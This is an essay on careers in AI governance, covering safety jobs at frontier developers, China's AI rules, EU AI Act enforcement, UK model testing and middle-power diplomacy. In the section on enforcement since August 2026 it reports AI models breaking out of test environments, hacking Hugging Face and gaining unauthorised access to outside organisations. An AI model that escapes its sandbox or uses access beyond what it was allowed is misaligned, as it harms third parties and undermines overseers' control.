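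80,000 Hours therefore advises people to build a network and a reputation before they know when they will need them. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Long-time biosecurity specialists very quickly became trusted advisers when COVID-19 struck. AI specialists could gain influence in the same way after a serious AI incident, but mostly those whom officials already know. Until then, a junior post may achieve little directly.

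### Safety jobs inside frontier developers

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) recommends considering jobs aimed directly at reducing risk, such as technical safety research, writing policies on when a company may release a model, and information security to prevent model theft. Safety researchers inside a company can often use stronger models and more computing power than researchers outside it. They can also test fixes on the system the public will use.

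Their work can spread to other companies. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its precautions to how dangerous its models became. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a year, apparently under its influence. But companies can weaken voluntary policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026).

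Safety staff also depend on their managers for resources. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Several of the team's senior members left in spring 2024, reportedly in part because it never received the promised computing power, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

The main objection to working at a frontier developer is that it helps the company race towards dangerous AI. This is clearly true of most jobs there, including sales and fundraising, and it can be true of safety work too. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, which probably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) still reduces risk overall, but acknowledges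 that experts disagree about which research does.

Some people defend jobs that speed up AI by arguing that slow progress now could make later progress more sudden, because computer chips would keep accumulating. Others argue that a responsible company should stay ahead of reckless ones, which only works if a responsible company exists. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that one more person hardly matters, since about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021. But frontier developers employ only a small fraction of the field, and a good researcher at one of them probably speeds up progress by far more than one part in 6,000.

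80,000 Hours recommends avoiding work whose primary effect is to accelerate AI progress, and it rejects the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up would.

A good salary and company shares can make it hard to leave, and colleagues may gradually persuade a newcomer to take the risks less seriously. People who take one of these jobs should keep enough savings to resign and stay in touch with safety researchers elsewhere. Those who rule out working for the developers have less reason to move to San Francisco, but they can still do related work at CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute or nonprofits such as METR.

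### China's developers, rules and safety institutions

China's leading developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Tencent, Baidu and Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded. Since 2023 companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete security assessments and file information about their algorithms with the authorities. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the internet. These rules give the Chinese government more formal control over releases than the US government has, but the assessments are largely about what a chatbot may say, so passing one is weak evidence that a model will not fail catastrophically.

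The government has begun to discuss those failures too. According to 80,000 Hours, China acknowledged in a 2025 framework that humans could lose control of AI or misuse it to make biological or nuclear weapons. The premier, Li Qiang, has proposed an international organisation to coordinate the regulation of advanced AI. The framework and the proposal don't bind developers, but they give Chinese officials a reason to listen to people who work on such risks.

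Several institutions employ those people. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a Peking University lab publish safety research on frontier systems, and the Beijing Academy of AI holds conferences that bring Chinese and foreign researchers together. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology works under the industry ministry. The dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance chairs an expert committee that the science ministry set up. Researchers at such places have a more direct route to policymakers than most think tank staff in London or Washington, though their ties to the state probably limit how freely they can criticise it.

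China also restricts exports of some AI technology. In 2020 it added personalised content-recommendation technology to its export-control catalogue. If it applied similar controls to frontier models, safety researchers in China could find it much harder to send unreleased models to foreign laboratories for testing.

### Careers in US–China coordination

The main argument for a China-related career is that neither country can deal with the danger alone. A country that slows down its AI companies to reduce the risk of a catastrophe bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone else. Each government therefore has reason to do too little unless the other does its part. According to Daws, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has included dialogue with China among the priorities he set out for the White House task force.

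80,000 Hours adds that the work is neglected. It also says the work has good fallback options, because governments and companies need people who understand China for many other reasons. In 2021, it estimated that around 100 people worldwide were working full-time on AI coordination between China and the West. There is some evidence of interest on the Chinese side. In a 2020 survey of 49 Chinese AI researchers, cited in 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, 96% agreed that international conventions were needed. However, the sample was small, and such a general statement is easy to agree with.

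80,000 Hours expects the typical person in this career to have little impact, because four things have to be true at once:

- The person is in the right job when an important decision comes up.
- They have the judgement and knowledge to improve it.
- Advanced AI turns out to have very large benefits or dangers.
- Coordination is possible but would not happen anyway.

If the four conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%. At 30% each, it would be less than 1%. The career can still have a high expected impact, since success could matter enormously. Most of these conditions also apply to AI policy work in Washington or Brussels, so they are a weak reason to prefer those cities. Only the coordination condition is specific to this career, and someone sceptical about relations between the two countries should dispute that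 one.

The work can also do harm. A person who approaches officials without consulting others could damage a relationship that many people depend on, and a compromise that looks useful may help someone build AI for surveillance or war.

**Chinese nationals** have the best access to posts close to the government. The strongest candidates for the most influential posts have usually studied at a top Chinese university such as Peking, Tsinghua or Renmin, and employers tend to prefer first degrees in computer science or engineering over the humanities. A student who wants one of these posts might therefore do better to take a first degree in China, even if a foreign university is more prestigious. Chinese nationals could also work on science and technology policy inside the government, but 80,000 Hours hasn't investigated this path.

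Safety researchers can also join Chinese companies, but the objection about helping the race applies there too. 80,000 Hours recommends these jobs only where the leadership already cares about the risks, because attitudes are hard to change from inside. DeepSeek has also advertised compliance jobs for lawyers, under titles such as "AGI Legal Counsel".

**Members of the Chinese diaspora** may speak Chinese and understand both cultures without being Chinese citizens. This makes them well suited to technical jobs in China, unofficial dialogues between experts, and advising Western developers on how Chinese counterparts will read an announcement. Western companies seldom advertise these advisory jobs, so candidates may have to propose them. Under US clearance rules, diaspora members' family ties can count against them in national security work.

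**People with no background in China** can study how countries or AI systems might cooperate, or analyse Chinese policy at a think tank in the West. Those who read Chinese can also translate. Jeff Ding, who runs the *ChinAI* newsletter, points out that Western writing on AI is quickly translated for Chinese readers, but much less Chinese writing is translated for Western readers. Full-time translation jobs are rare, though. Learning Chinese well enough takes years, so someone who expects only five or six more useful years should probably choose this career only if they already know the language.

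### Does the most important country most need one more person?

The US government matters most for AI, but one more person doesn't necessarily make the most difference in the US. A country's importance depends on everything its government and companies do. A newcomer can change only a small part of that, and how much they can change varies from person to person.

Suppose decisions in Washington matter 50 times as much as decisions in someone's home capital. If that person is 20 times as likely to influence a major decision at home, and by the same amount, working in Washington still has two and a half times the expected impact. If they are 200 times as likely to do so at home, staying has four times the expected impact. A ratio that large is plausible because many federal jobs are closed to foreigners, who therefore have no chance of influencing decisions through those jobs.

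The most powerful government also isn't always the easiest to influence. If a president had firmly decided against regulation, a hundred more advocates might change nothing. Trump's Cabinet is divided, and the Senate had not settled who would test the models, so good advice may well make a difference in the US now. That could change within months, long before most students could finish a degree and find a job there.

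The inference is strongest for people who already have what a powerful country's institutions want. An American engineer with a good offer from CAISI has a strong case for taking it, and so does a foreign safety researcher whom a US developer will sponsor. A Tsinghua graduate with contacts in the science ministry might have little influence in Washington, but by staying in Beijing could help write China's rules for frontier models.

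## Influence from outside the frontier: EU law and British testing and diplomacy

The EU and the UK have less power over the leading developers than the US and China, which host most of them. But the developers want to sell to the EU's 450 million people, and they give a team of UK government testers access to their models. The case for a career in Brussels or London depends on how much influence these advantages bring.

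### How European rules reach other countries

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. It is de facto when companies follow the rules in countries that don't require them to, and de jure when other governments copy the rules. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) reports that 58% of popular websites let Americans delete their data and take it to another service, as the GDPR requires for Europeans, and that six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had adopted similar laws.

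The de facto effect results from two business decisions. A company first decides whether the EU market is worth the cost of the new rules. If it stays, it decides whether to sell its European version everywhere or keep a second version for other countries. Building on work by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, Siegmann and Anderljung list five conditions that favour selling one version:

- The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve much of it. (They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more.)
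- EU rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects.
- EU regulators can write workable rules and punish companies that break them.
- Customers keep buying even if the rules make the product dearer or worse.
- A second version would cost more than it brings in.

An inequality makes the last condition precise. For its sales outside the EU, a company prefers to sell the European version if

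R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is the revenue from the European version and V₁ is the running cost of keeping it compliant. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a separate version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules, and D is the cost of building and maintaining a second product.

Suppose a company could earn $100 million outside the EU from a separate version of its chatbot, or $97 million from the European version, which is slower and costs $1 million to keep compliant, and that V₂ and F are zero. If the two versions differ only by a notice on the screen, D is tiny and the company keeps both. If they differ in how the model was trained, and a second training run costs $50 million, the separate version leaves the company with $50 million and the European one with $96 million, so it sells the European version everywhere. Rules about training and testing should therefore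 spread more easily than rules about what users see.

Governments also copy EU rules because they trust the EU to have written a good law or want easier trade with it. The EU also promotes its rules in international standards bodies, and multinational companies that already comply may lobby for their local competitors to face the same duties. But a copied law may change little in practice. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, which had not led to much significant litigation even in the EU.

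### The 2022 prediction and the delayed rules

When the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of it would spread in both ways. They thought the de facto effect was most likely for "high-risk" products such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They also thought it might reach foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products are built, although the draft had no special duties for them.

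They thought the US federal government was unlikely to copy the Act, but that California might copy parts of it. They thought China was more likely than the US to copy it, because China had often borrowed from EU law. But they thought Chinese companies were less likely to follow EU rules abroad, since most of the big ones sold mainly at home and the others already made separate products for foreign markets.

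It is too early to test the prediction about high-risk products, because the EU has postponed the rules for them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the changes made by the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |
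| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (postponed) |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 (postponed) |

A maker of medical software has therefore had little reason so far to redesign its product worldwide. The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in force, and those duties matter most to frontier developers.

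### Who signed the Code of Practice

The final Act requires companies to notify the European Commission when they develop one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce its risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Its safety and security chapter covers risk assessment, outside safety evaluations and incident reports, and its other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

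Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

By early 2026 the Code had 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. TechInformed noted that the first list included no Chinese companies.

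This fits the prediction fairly well. Most leading American developers accepted European safety commitments, but Chinese companies did not. A developer usually sells the same model in many countries, so a risk assessment done for the EU also covers the model people use in Brazil.

But signing the Code doesn't show that a company has changed its behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had their own safety policies before the Code existed, so they may already have been doing some of what it requires. It would be stronger evidence if a company changed or held back a model worldwide because of a test the Code required. A company can also treat Europe differently without training a second model, by releasing the model later there or leaving out a feature.

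### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from a company, get access to its models for testing, require it to reduce a risk and fine it up to 3% of its global annual sales. The office can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

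The staff is small for such a task. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people. The European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough.

The AI Office began using them quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mätzler described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with model testing.

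Two incidents from the summer have become the first big test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing. The AI Office asked both companies for more information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

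By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg story with unnamed sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies. The main legal dispute is over the Act's research exemption. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. If they are right, the EU may have little power over a dangerous model until the developer puts it on the market.

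National governments have moved more slowly. They share responsibility for enforcing the postponed high-risk rules, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. An EU citizen who understands AI may therefore find plenty to do in a ministry at home, although most of the work will be about medical devices and hiring software rather than frontier models.

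### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, looks a lot like the EU's law. It places heavier duties on "high-impact" uses of AI, requires labels on AI-generated content and sets safety duties for models trained with the most computing power. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a local representative.

The Korean law's penalties are much weaker than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year. An EU fine for a company with yearly sales of $50 billion could reach $1.5 billion. The Korean law also does not ban any uses of AI outright.

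Brazil's bill is closer to the European original. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 would ban some uses as an "excessive risk", regulate high-risk ones and give rights to people affected by AI decisions. Fines could reach 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) or 2% of a company's revenue. The bill then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies.

Both cases fit the expectation that EU rules would spread most easily to countries smaller than the US and China. But as Siegmann and Anderljung warn, it is hard to tell whether a government has copied the EU or responded to the same problem in a similar way. California's SB 53, for example, resembles the Code's safety chapter, but both may have drawn on companies' existing safety policies.

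South Korea already regulates high-impact uses of AI, almost two years before the EU's high-risk rules apply. If the EU's rules prove unworkable or the EU weakens them further, other governments may stop copying them. Someone who works on the EU rules therefore can't assume that they will shape laws elsewhere.

### Objections to working in Brussels

In the 2022 post *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, Nicolas counted about five people from effective altruism working full-time on EU AI governance and collected arguments for and against joining them. Several of the arguments against can be compared with what has happened since.

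**The EU has no leading developers.** Nicolas cited a survey that found that only 10 of 74 projects aiming at AGI were in the EU, and none of those were among the best funded. If a region's influence depends on its share of the industry, the EU's should decline. The main reply is that foreign companies can follow European rules too, and the list of signatories supports this. The Dutch company ASML also has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, although Nicolas doubted that the EU would ever use this as leverage. Still, the EU's threats against foreign companies are mostly limited to fines or the loss of its market, while a government that hosts a developer has more options.

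**The EU decides slowly.** One commenter thought that governing AGI would require quick, decisive action and had trouble imagining the EU taking it. The 27 member states keep a lot of control, the EU budget is about 1.5% of GDP compared with about 20% for the US federal government, and the Commission has nothing like an executive order. Nicolas conceded that the US would have an advantage in an emergency lasting three to six months. Over longer periods, though, the EU passed technology laws fairly easily while Congress was deadlocked, and an agency set up in advance could act quickly in an emergency.

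The summer of 2026 partly tested that reply. The AI Office's powers took effect a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so it could question OpenAI without waiting for a new law. Even so, a formal investigation will have taken about five or six months to open, if it keeps to the reported schedule. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

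**The EU has no military role.** Member states are mainly responsible for defence and intelligence, and the AI Act exempts military uses. If a defence ministry or an intelligence agency built the first AGI, the EU could do very little about it. So far companies have built the leading models, so this is more a concern for the future than a reason to ignore the EU today. The concern would become much stronger if the US government took over a frontier project.

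**The EU could fall apart.** Brexit showed that members can leave, and disputes over migration and the rule of law continue. But the debt crisis of 2010 and COVID-19 generally left EU institutions with more power. National laws based on EU rules would survive a collapse, though an official's knowledge of how the Commission works would lose most of its value. The risk of collapse matters less if AI timelines are short, because the EU is unlikely to break up within five years.

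**European rules would slow only American companies.** US developers earn more in Europe than Chinese ones do, so the rules could help China catch up. According to Nicolas, this argument is strongest if AI is easy to align, because the main question is then who builds AGI first. The argument also assumes that Chinese developers would use AGI worse than American ones, and that safety rules slow research.

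If alignment is hard, extra caution at the leading companies may be worth some loss of speed. The Code's safety chapter mostly requires companies to assess and report risks, which takes time and staff but doesn't limit a model's abilities. The Act's duties also apply to any Chinese company that offers an advanced model in the EU. Still, the only two companies known to be facing investigation over the summer's incidents are American, which is some evidence for the concern that the rules burden American companies more than Chinese ones.

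The case for working in Brussels is stronger on timing than it was in 2022. Nicolas noted that year that EU law would matter least if AGI arrived in under five years, before companies had adjusted to it. The law is now in force, so someone who joins the AI Office can use existing powers immediately.

### What a junior official can change

*More EAs should consider working for the EU*, a February 2026 post by current and former Commission staff, argues that fairly junior officials can make very influential decisions. Politicians settle the most visible disputes but leave many technical details to officials. The post gives the example of choosing which evaluations frontier developers have to run. A badly chosen evaluation could miss a model's most dangerous ability, and few voters or ministers would notice.

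Officials have much less freedom once an issue becomes political. The Commission spent years carefully drafting a plan to ban cages for about 300 million farm animals, then dropped it in 2023 after protests by farmers.

Impact varies widely between units, the small divisions in which officials work. According to the post, some officials control whole chapters of a bill or tens of millions of euros a year, while most Commission jobs have fairly low impact. Seniority matters surprisingly little. The most influential units are often no harder to join than others, because most applicants are looking for something else. But outsiders struggle to identify these units, so the staff advise people to talk to insiders before they choose.

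Good advice on which post to take is worth the trouble if a few posts have far more impact than the rest. If 5% of posts have an impact of 100 and the others have an impact of 1, someone who takes a post at random has an expected impact of about 6. If advice raises their chance of getting one of the best posts to 15%, their expected impact rises to about 16. Posts also differ in how much one more person adds to the staff, which is almost 3% in a 36-person evaluation unit but only about 0.003% in the Commission, with its staff of 32,000.

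The post estimates that about two dozen people across all the EU institutions have links to effective altruism, often only one or two for each major problem. It argues that often none of such a person's impact would have happened without them, because someone else in the same job would probably have had different values.

One commenter with experience of the institutions disagreed, saying that the health and environment departments had been full of idealists for decades, many of whom had never heard of effective altruism. Belonging to a movement is a poor measure of whether someone cares about reducing risk, so the post probably exaggerates how replaceable ordinary officials are. The point may hold better at the AI Office, where technical knowledge of frontier models is the scarce quality. The commenter also warned that idealists who moved to less sympathetic departments clashed with colleagues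 and were sometimes harassed.

Few candidates succeed in the Commission's competitions, so an EU citizen who can test models should watch for the AI Office's own vacancies and ask which unit each one is in.

### Leicht's objection

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) that people outside the US should give up trying to control American developers. He accepts that the Code's safety chapter is a very effective way to implement the Act's rules on general-purpose models. But he expects it to fail when a rule becomes a real burden, because the developer can then ask the US administration for help and use its own economic weight against the EU.

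Leicht argues that foreign rules work best when few politicians are watching. Mid-level officials agree on the details, companies build compliance teams, and by the time anyone powerful objects, the rules are hard to remove. The GDPR may have succeeded this way. But AI is now a major political issue, and the US government watches closely for foreign laws that affect American technology companies. Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European regulation of American AI.

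He adds that American opponents can dismiss AI safety as a European import, and that European advocates lose influence at home if they seem to put a global mission ahead of their own country's interests. He also questions whether the Code achieves much more than California's SB 53. He would prefer people in these countries to help their own country prepare for AI's effects.

European rules can be useful before they become a heavy burden. Incident reports and outside evaluations cost a developer little compared with training a model, and a regulator can learn from them about dangers that the company would otherwise have kept to itself. The AI Office can also ask for access to a model and order its withdrawal, powers that SB 53 does not provide.

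European rules also insure against the loss of American ones, since Congress has been considering bills that would override state laws. Suppose the Code adds 10 units of safety while California's law stands, but would add 100 if Congress overrode that law without a good replacement. If the chance of such an override is 25%, the Code's expected value is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 32.5 units, more than three times its value with California's law in place.

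The events since January count somewhat against Leicht. The AI Office has used its powers against two American companies and seems willing to go further. But it has not fined either of them or forced them to change a model, so his central claim is still untested. If the Commission orders a costly change and the companies comply, he will look wrong. If it drops the case after American threats, that would be bad news for anyone considering a career in enforcement. Even then, officials who evaluate models would produce useful information, so Leicht's objection applies less to their jobs than to jobs that involve imposing fines.

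### What the UK can learn by testing models

The AI Security Institute, which Britain set up in 2023, depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Companies give its researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get, sometimes before a model is released and with its safeguards switched off. The institute can't fine a developer or block a release.

This access made the institute's latest cyber tests possible. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network was well protected and had no deliberately planted weakness, and both models did original security research to get in. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

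The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended company. But models are clearly improving at this kind of task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on this network, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026.

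The tests supported OpenAI's own decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. An outside check is most valuable when a company has an incentive to choose a lower rating, because the institute can contradict the company and warn ministers. Someone who designs these tests can therefore influence within weeks how governments and companies understand a model. But they can't make the company act on the results, and the company could end the arrangement if it disliked the results.

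The institute has years of testing experience but no legal authority over developers, while the AI Office has that authority and a small evaluation team. A technical researcher who can legally work in either London or Brussels might learn more at the institute and have more formal power at the AI Office.

### The Manchester Compact and the missing AI bill

Britain also hopes to influence AI through diplomacy. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair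 a new Cabinet committee on AI.

The G20 includes both the US and China, so an agreement there could reach every government with a leading developer, but it will be hard to get both to accept anything demanding. In 2023 Britain persuaded the US, China and more than twenty other countries to sign the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but created no binding duties. Two summits later, in Paris in 2025, Britain itself refused to sign the final declaration. Another statement of principles might change very little, but a compact that required companies to report incidents to an independent body would go well beyond Bletchley.

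Britain has no law specifically for frontier developers. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026). This order makes some sense, because a strict British law might push companies to release models elsewhere first. But with this order, if the G20 talks are slow, the institute's access will continue to depend on the companies' goodwill.

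For a British official, 2027 could be an unusually good year to work on AI diplomacy, since the host drafts much of the text and sets the agenda. Students, and people who would have to move to Britain and wait years for a security clearance, will mostly arrive too late to work on the Compact. They could still help with a British AI bill if the government introduces one after the talks, and the institute will need testers for as long as developers give it access.

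## What smaller countries can influence

Most governments have neither the EU's market nor Britain's access to unreleased models, but they can still influence AI. Any country can try policies that other governments might copy, take part in negotiating international agreements, and work to prepare its own society for AI. Only a handful can also control supplies that chipmakers need.

So far most of these governments have been cautious. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had addressed at least three of four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside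 the EU no government legally required developers to evaluate their models. An early-career researcher would find plenty of gaps to fill, though some may exist because ministers don't want to upset companies they depend on.

### Policies that other countries copy

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy influences another's. Carlier (2020), in *Longtermist reasons to work for innovative governments*, argued that people who care about the long-term future should consider working for the governments most willing to try new institutions, even if those governments have little power. Only a government can test some ideas, such as a new kind of AI regulator. A successful trial also makes the idea less risky for the next government. Carlier called the case speculative and left open which governments are most innovative.

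In 2021 five members of Effective Altruism Norway made a fuller case, using the Nordic countries as an example. They argued that decision-makers are easier to reach in small countries. Norway's parliament has 169 seats for about 5.6 million people, or one for every 33,000, while the US Congress has one for about every 640,000. Politicians and lobbyists in a small capital often know each other. Every Norwegian prime minister of the previous 30 years had also belonged to a party's youth wing, where a student can meet future ministers.

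The Norwegians also thought that small, well-run countries are safer places to test reforms. A strong welfare state protects people if a reform fails, and a competent civil service makes it easier to tell a bad idea from a good one carried out badly. They also thought that people have a large advantage in policy careers in their home country, because so much depends on contacts and knowing the culture. They therefore advised funders to look for talented people wherever they already live.

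Ireland's smoking ban is a good example of a policy spreading from a small country to others. In March 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces, including pubs. Norway followed within three months, Scotland in 2006 and England in 2007. Researchers soon found that the air in Irish pubs was cleaner and bar staff were healthier, which gave ministers elsewhere evidence to cite.

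But people who commented on the Norwegian argument doubted that it would work for AI. One thought that the US and China are more likely to copy their own states and provinces than the Nordic countries. Smoking bans are an example of this, since California banned smoking in bars in 1998 and other American states didn't need to look to Ireland. The same commenter warned that policies may spread slowly between countries. Over the next decade or two, a lot will depend on how officials in powerful countries use the authority they already have, and copying another country's law won't give them good judgement.

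The Norwegian authors said from the start that the US, China and the EU should remain the movement's main focus. They also conceded that someone mainly worried about a specific, urgent problem may prefer to work on it more directly in the countries that matter most.

### When policies spread

Political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied how smoking rules spread among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. Cities learned from earlier adopters, imitated larger cities, competed with their neighbours and gave in to pressure from their states. Large cities were less likely to imitate, compete or give in to pressure. If countries behave like cities, a small country can't rely on its good reputation to influence Washington and will have to show results. The Norwegian authors expected reputation to help, but mainly with poorer countries.

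Septiono and colleagues followed 510 Indonesian districts from 2004 to 2015, 143 of which adopted smoke-free policies. The odds of adoption were about twice as high in districts whose neighbours already had such a policy, and about a third as high in districts that produced a lot of tobacco. By analogy, a country with large AI companies may be the last to copy a strict AI law.

A former civil servant who replied to Carlier said that whenever a major new policy was proposed, colleagues in government would ask what other countries did. From outside government, though, this person found it hard to get ministers to adopt even policies that already existed abroad. They suspected that a policy with concrete benefits, such as a style of policing that has cut crime, spreads more easily than one that might improve the world in 100 years.

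A rule that prevents a rare catastrophe produces no visible success, so other countries are less likely to copy it. A small country that wants others to copy its AI safety policies would do better to start with one that shows results within a year or two, such as a system for reporting AI incidents.

Suppose a Norwegian reporting system does 1 unit of good in Norway, and a similar one would do 100 units in the US. If the Norwegian trial raises the chance of American adoption by two percentage points, its influence abroad is worth 2 units, twice its effect at home. If there is only a 50% chance that American adoption would come in time to matter, that value falls to 1 unit. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small chance of influencing a large country can be a big part of the value of working in a small one.

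### Joint tests, declarations and the UN

Government bodies that test AI models work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

One of the network's most useful projects so far tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, and other participants included Kenya, Canada and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Smaller countries have an advantage in this kind of testing because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and someone has to know that language well enough to notice.

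The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in December 2025 (British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The network can't make developers do anything, and China isn't a member. CAISI, the American member, has said that it will use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026). The network is therefore a good place to agree on how to test models, but a poor place to agree on limits.

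Other governments have tried to go further. On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers committed to disclosing known risks and to having ways of shutting down a model, even during training and internal use, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

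The declaration sets no penalties, and it asks developers to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". The US, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign it. Its value will depend on the follow-up. Somebody has to design the standard format and decide what belongs in the repository, and a junior official from Norway or Sierra Leone could do much of that work.

Costa Rica and Spain led the UN negotiations that in August 2025 created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Leicht is sceptical of UN diplomacy on AI. He points out that the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects, and he suspects that most of the powerful decision-makers on AI have never heard of the campaign at the UN for "red lines", or agreed limits on AI.

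Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that fast progress towards global AI governance may be politically feasible only in a crisis. Someone who drafts treaty language in a small country's foreign ministry might therefore see it ignored for years and then adopted within weeks. But the crisis might never come, or might come too late for any treaty to help.

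### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

Conjecture, an AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, have proposed an agreement that middle powers could start without the US or China. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued with dangerous research, the penalties would grow from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat and claim a right of self-defence.

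The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. The EU and India together would just about qualify. The proposers expect membership to become more attractive as the group grows, until each superpower could isolate the other by joining. They admit that timing is critical, because a government that believes it is close to superintelligence may accept almost any economic loss to get there.

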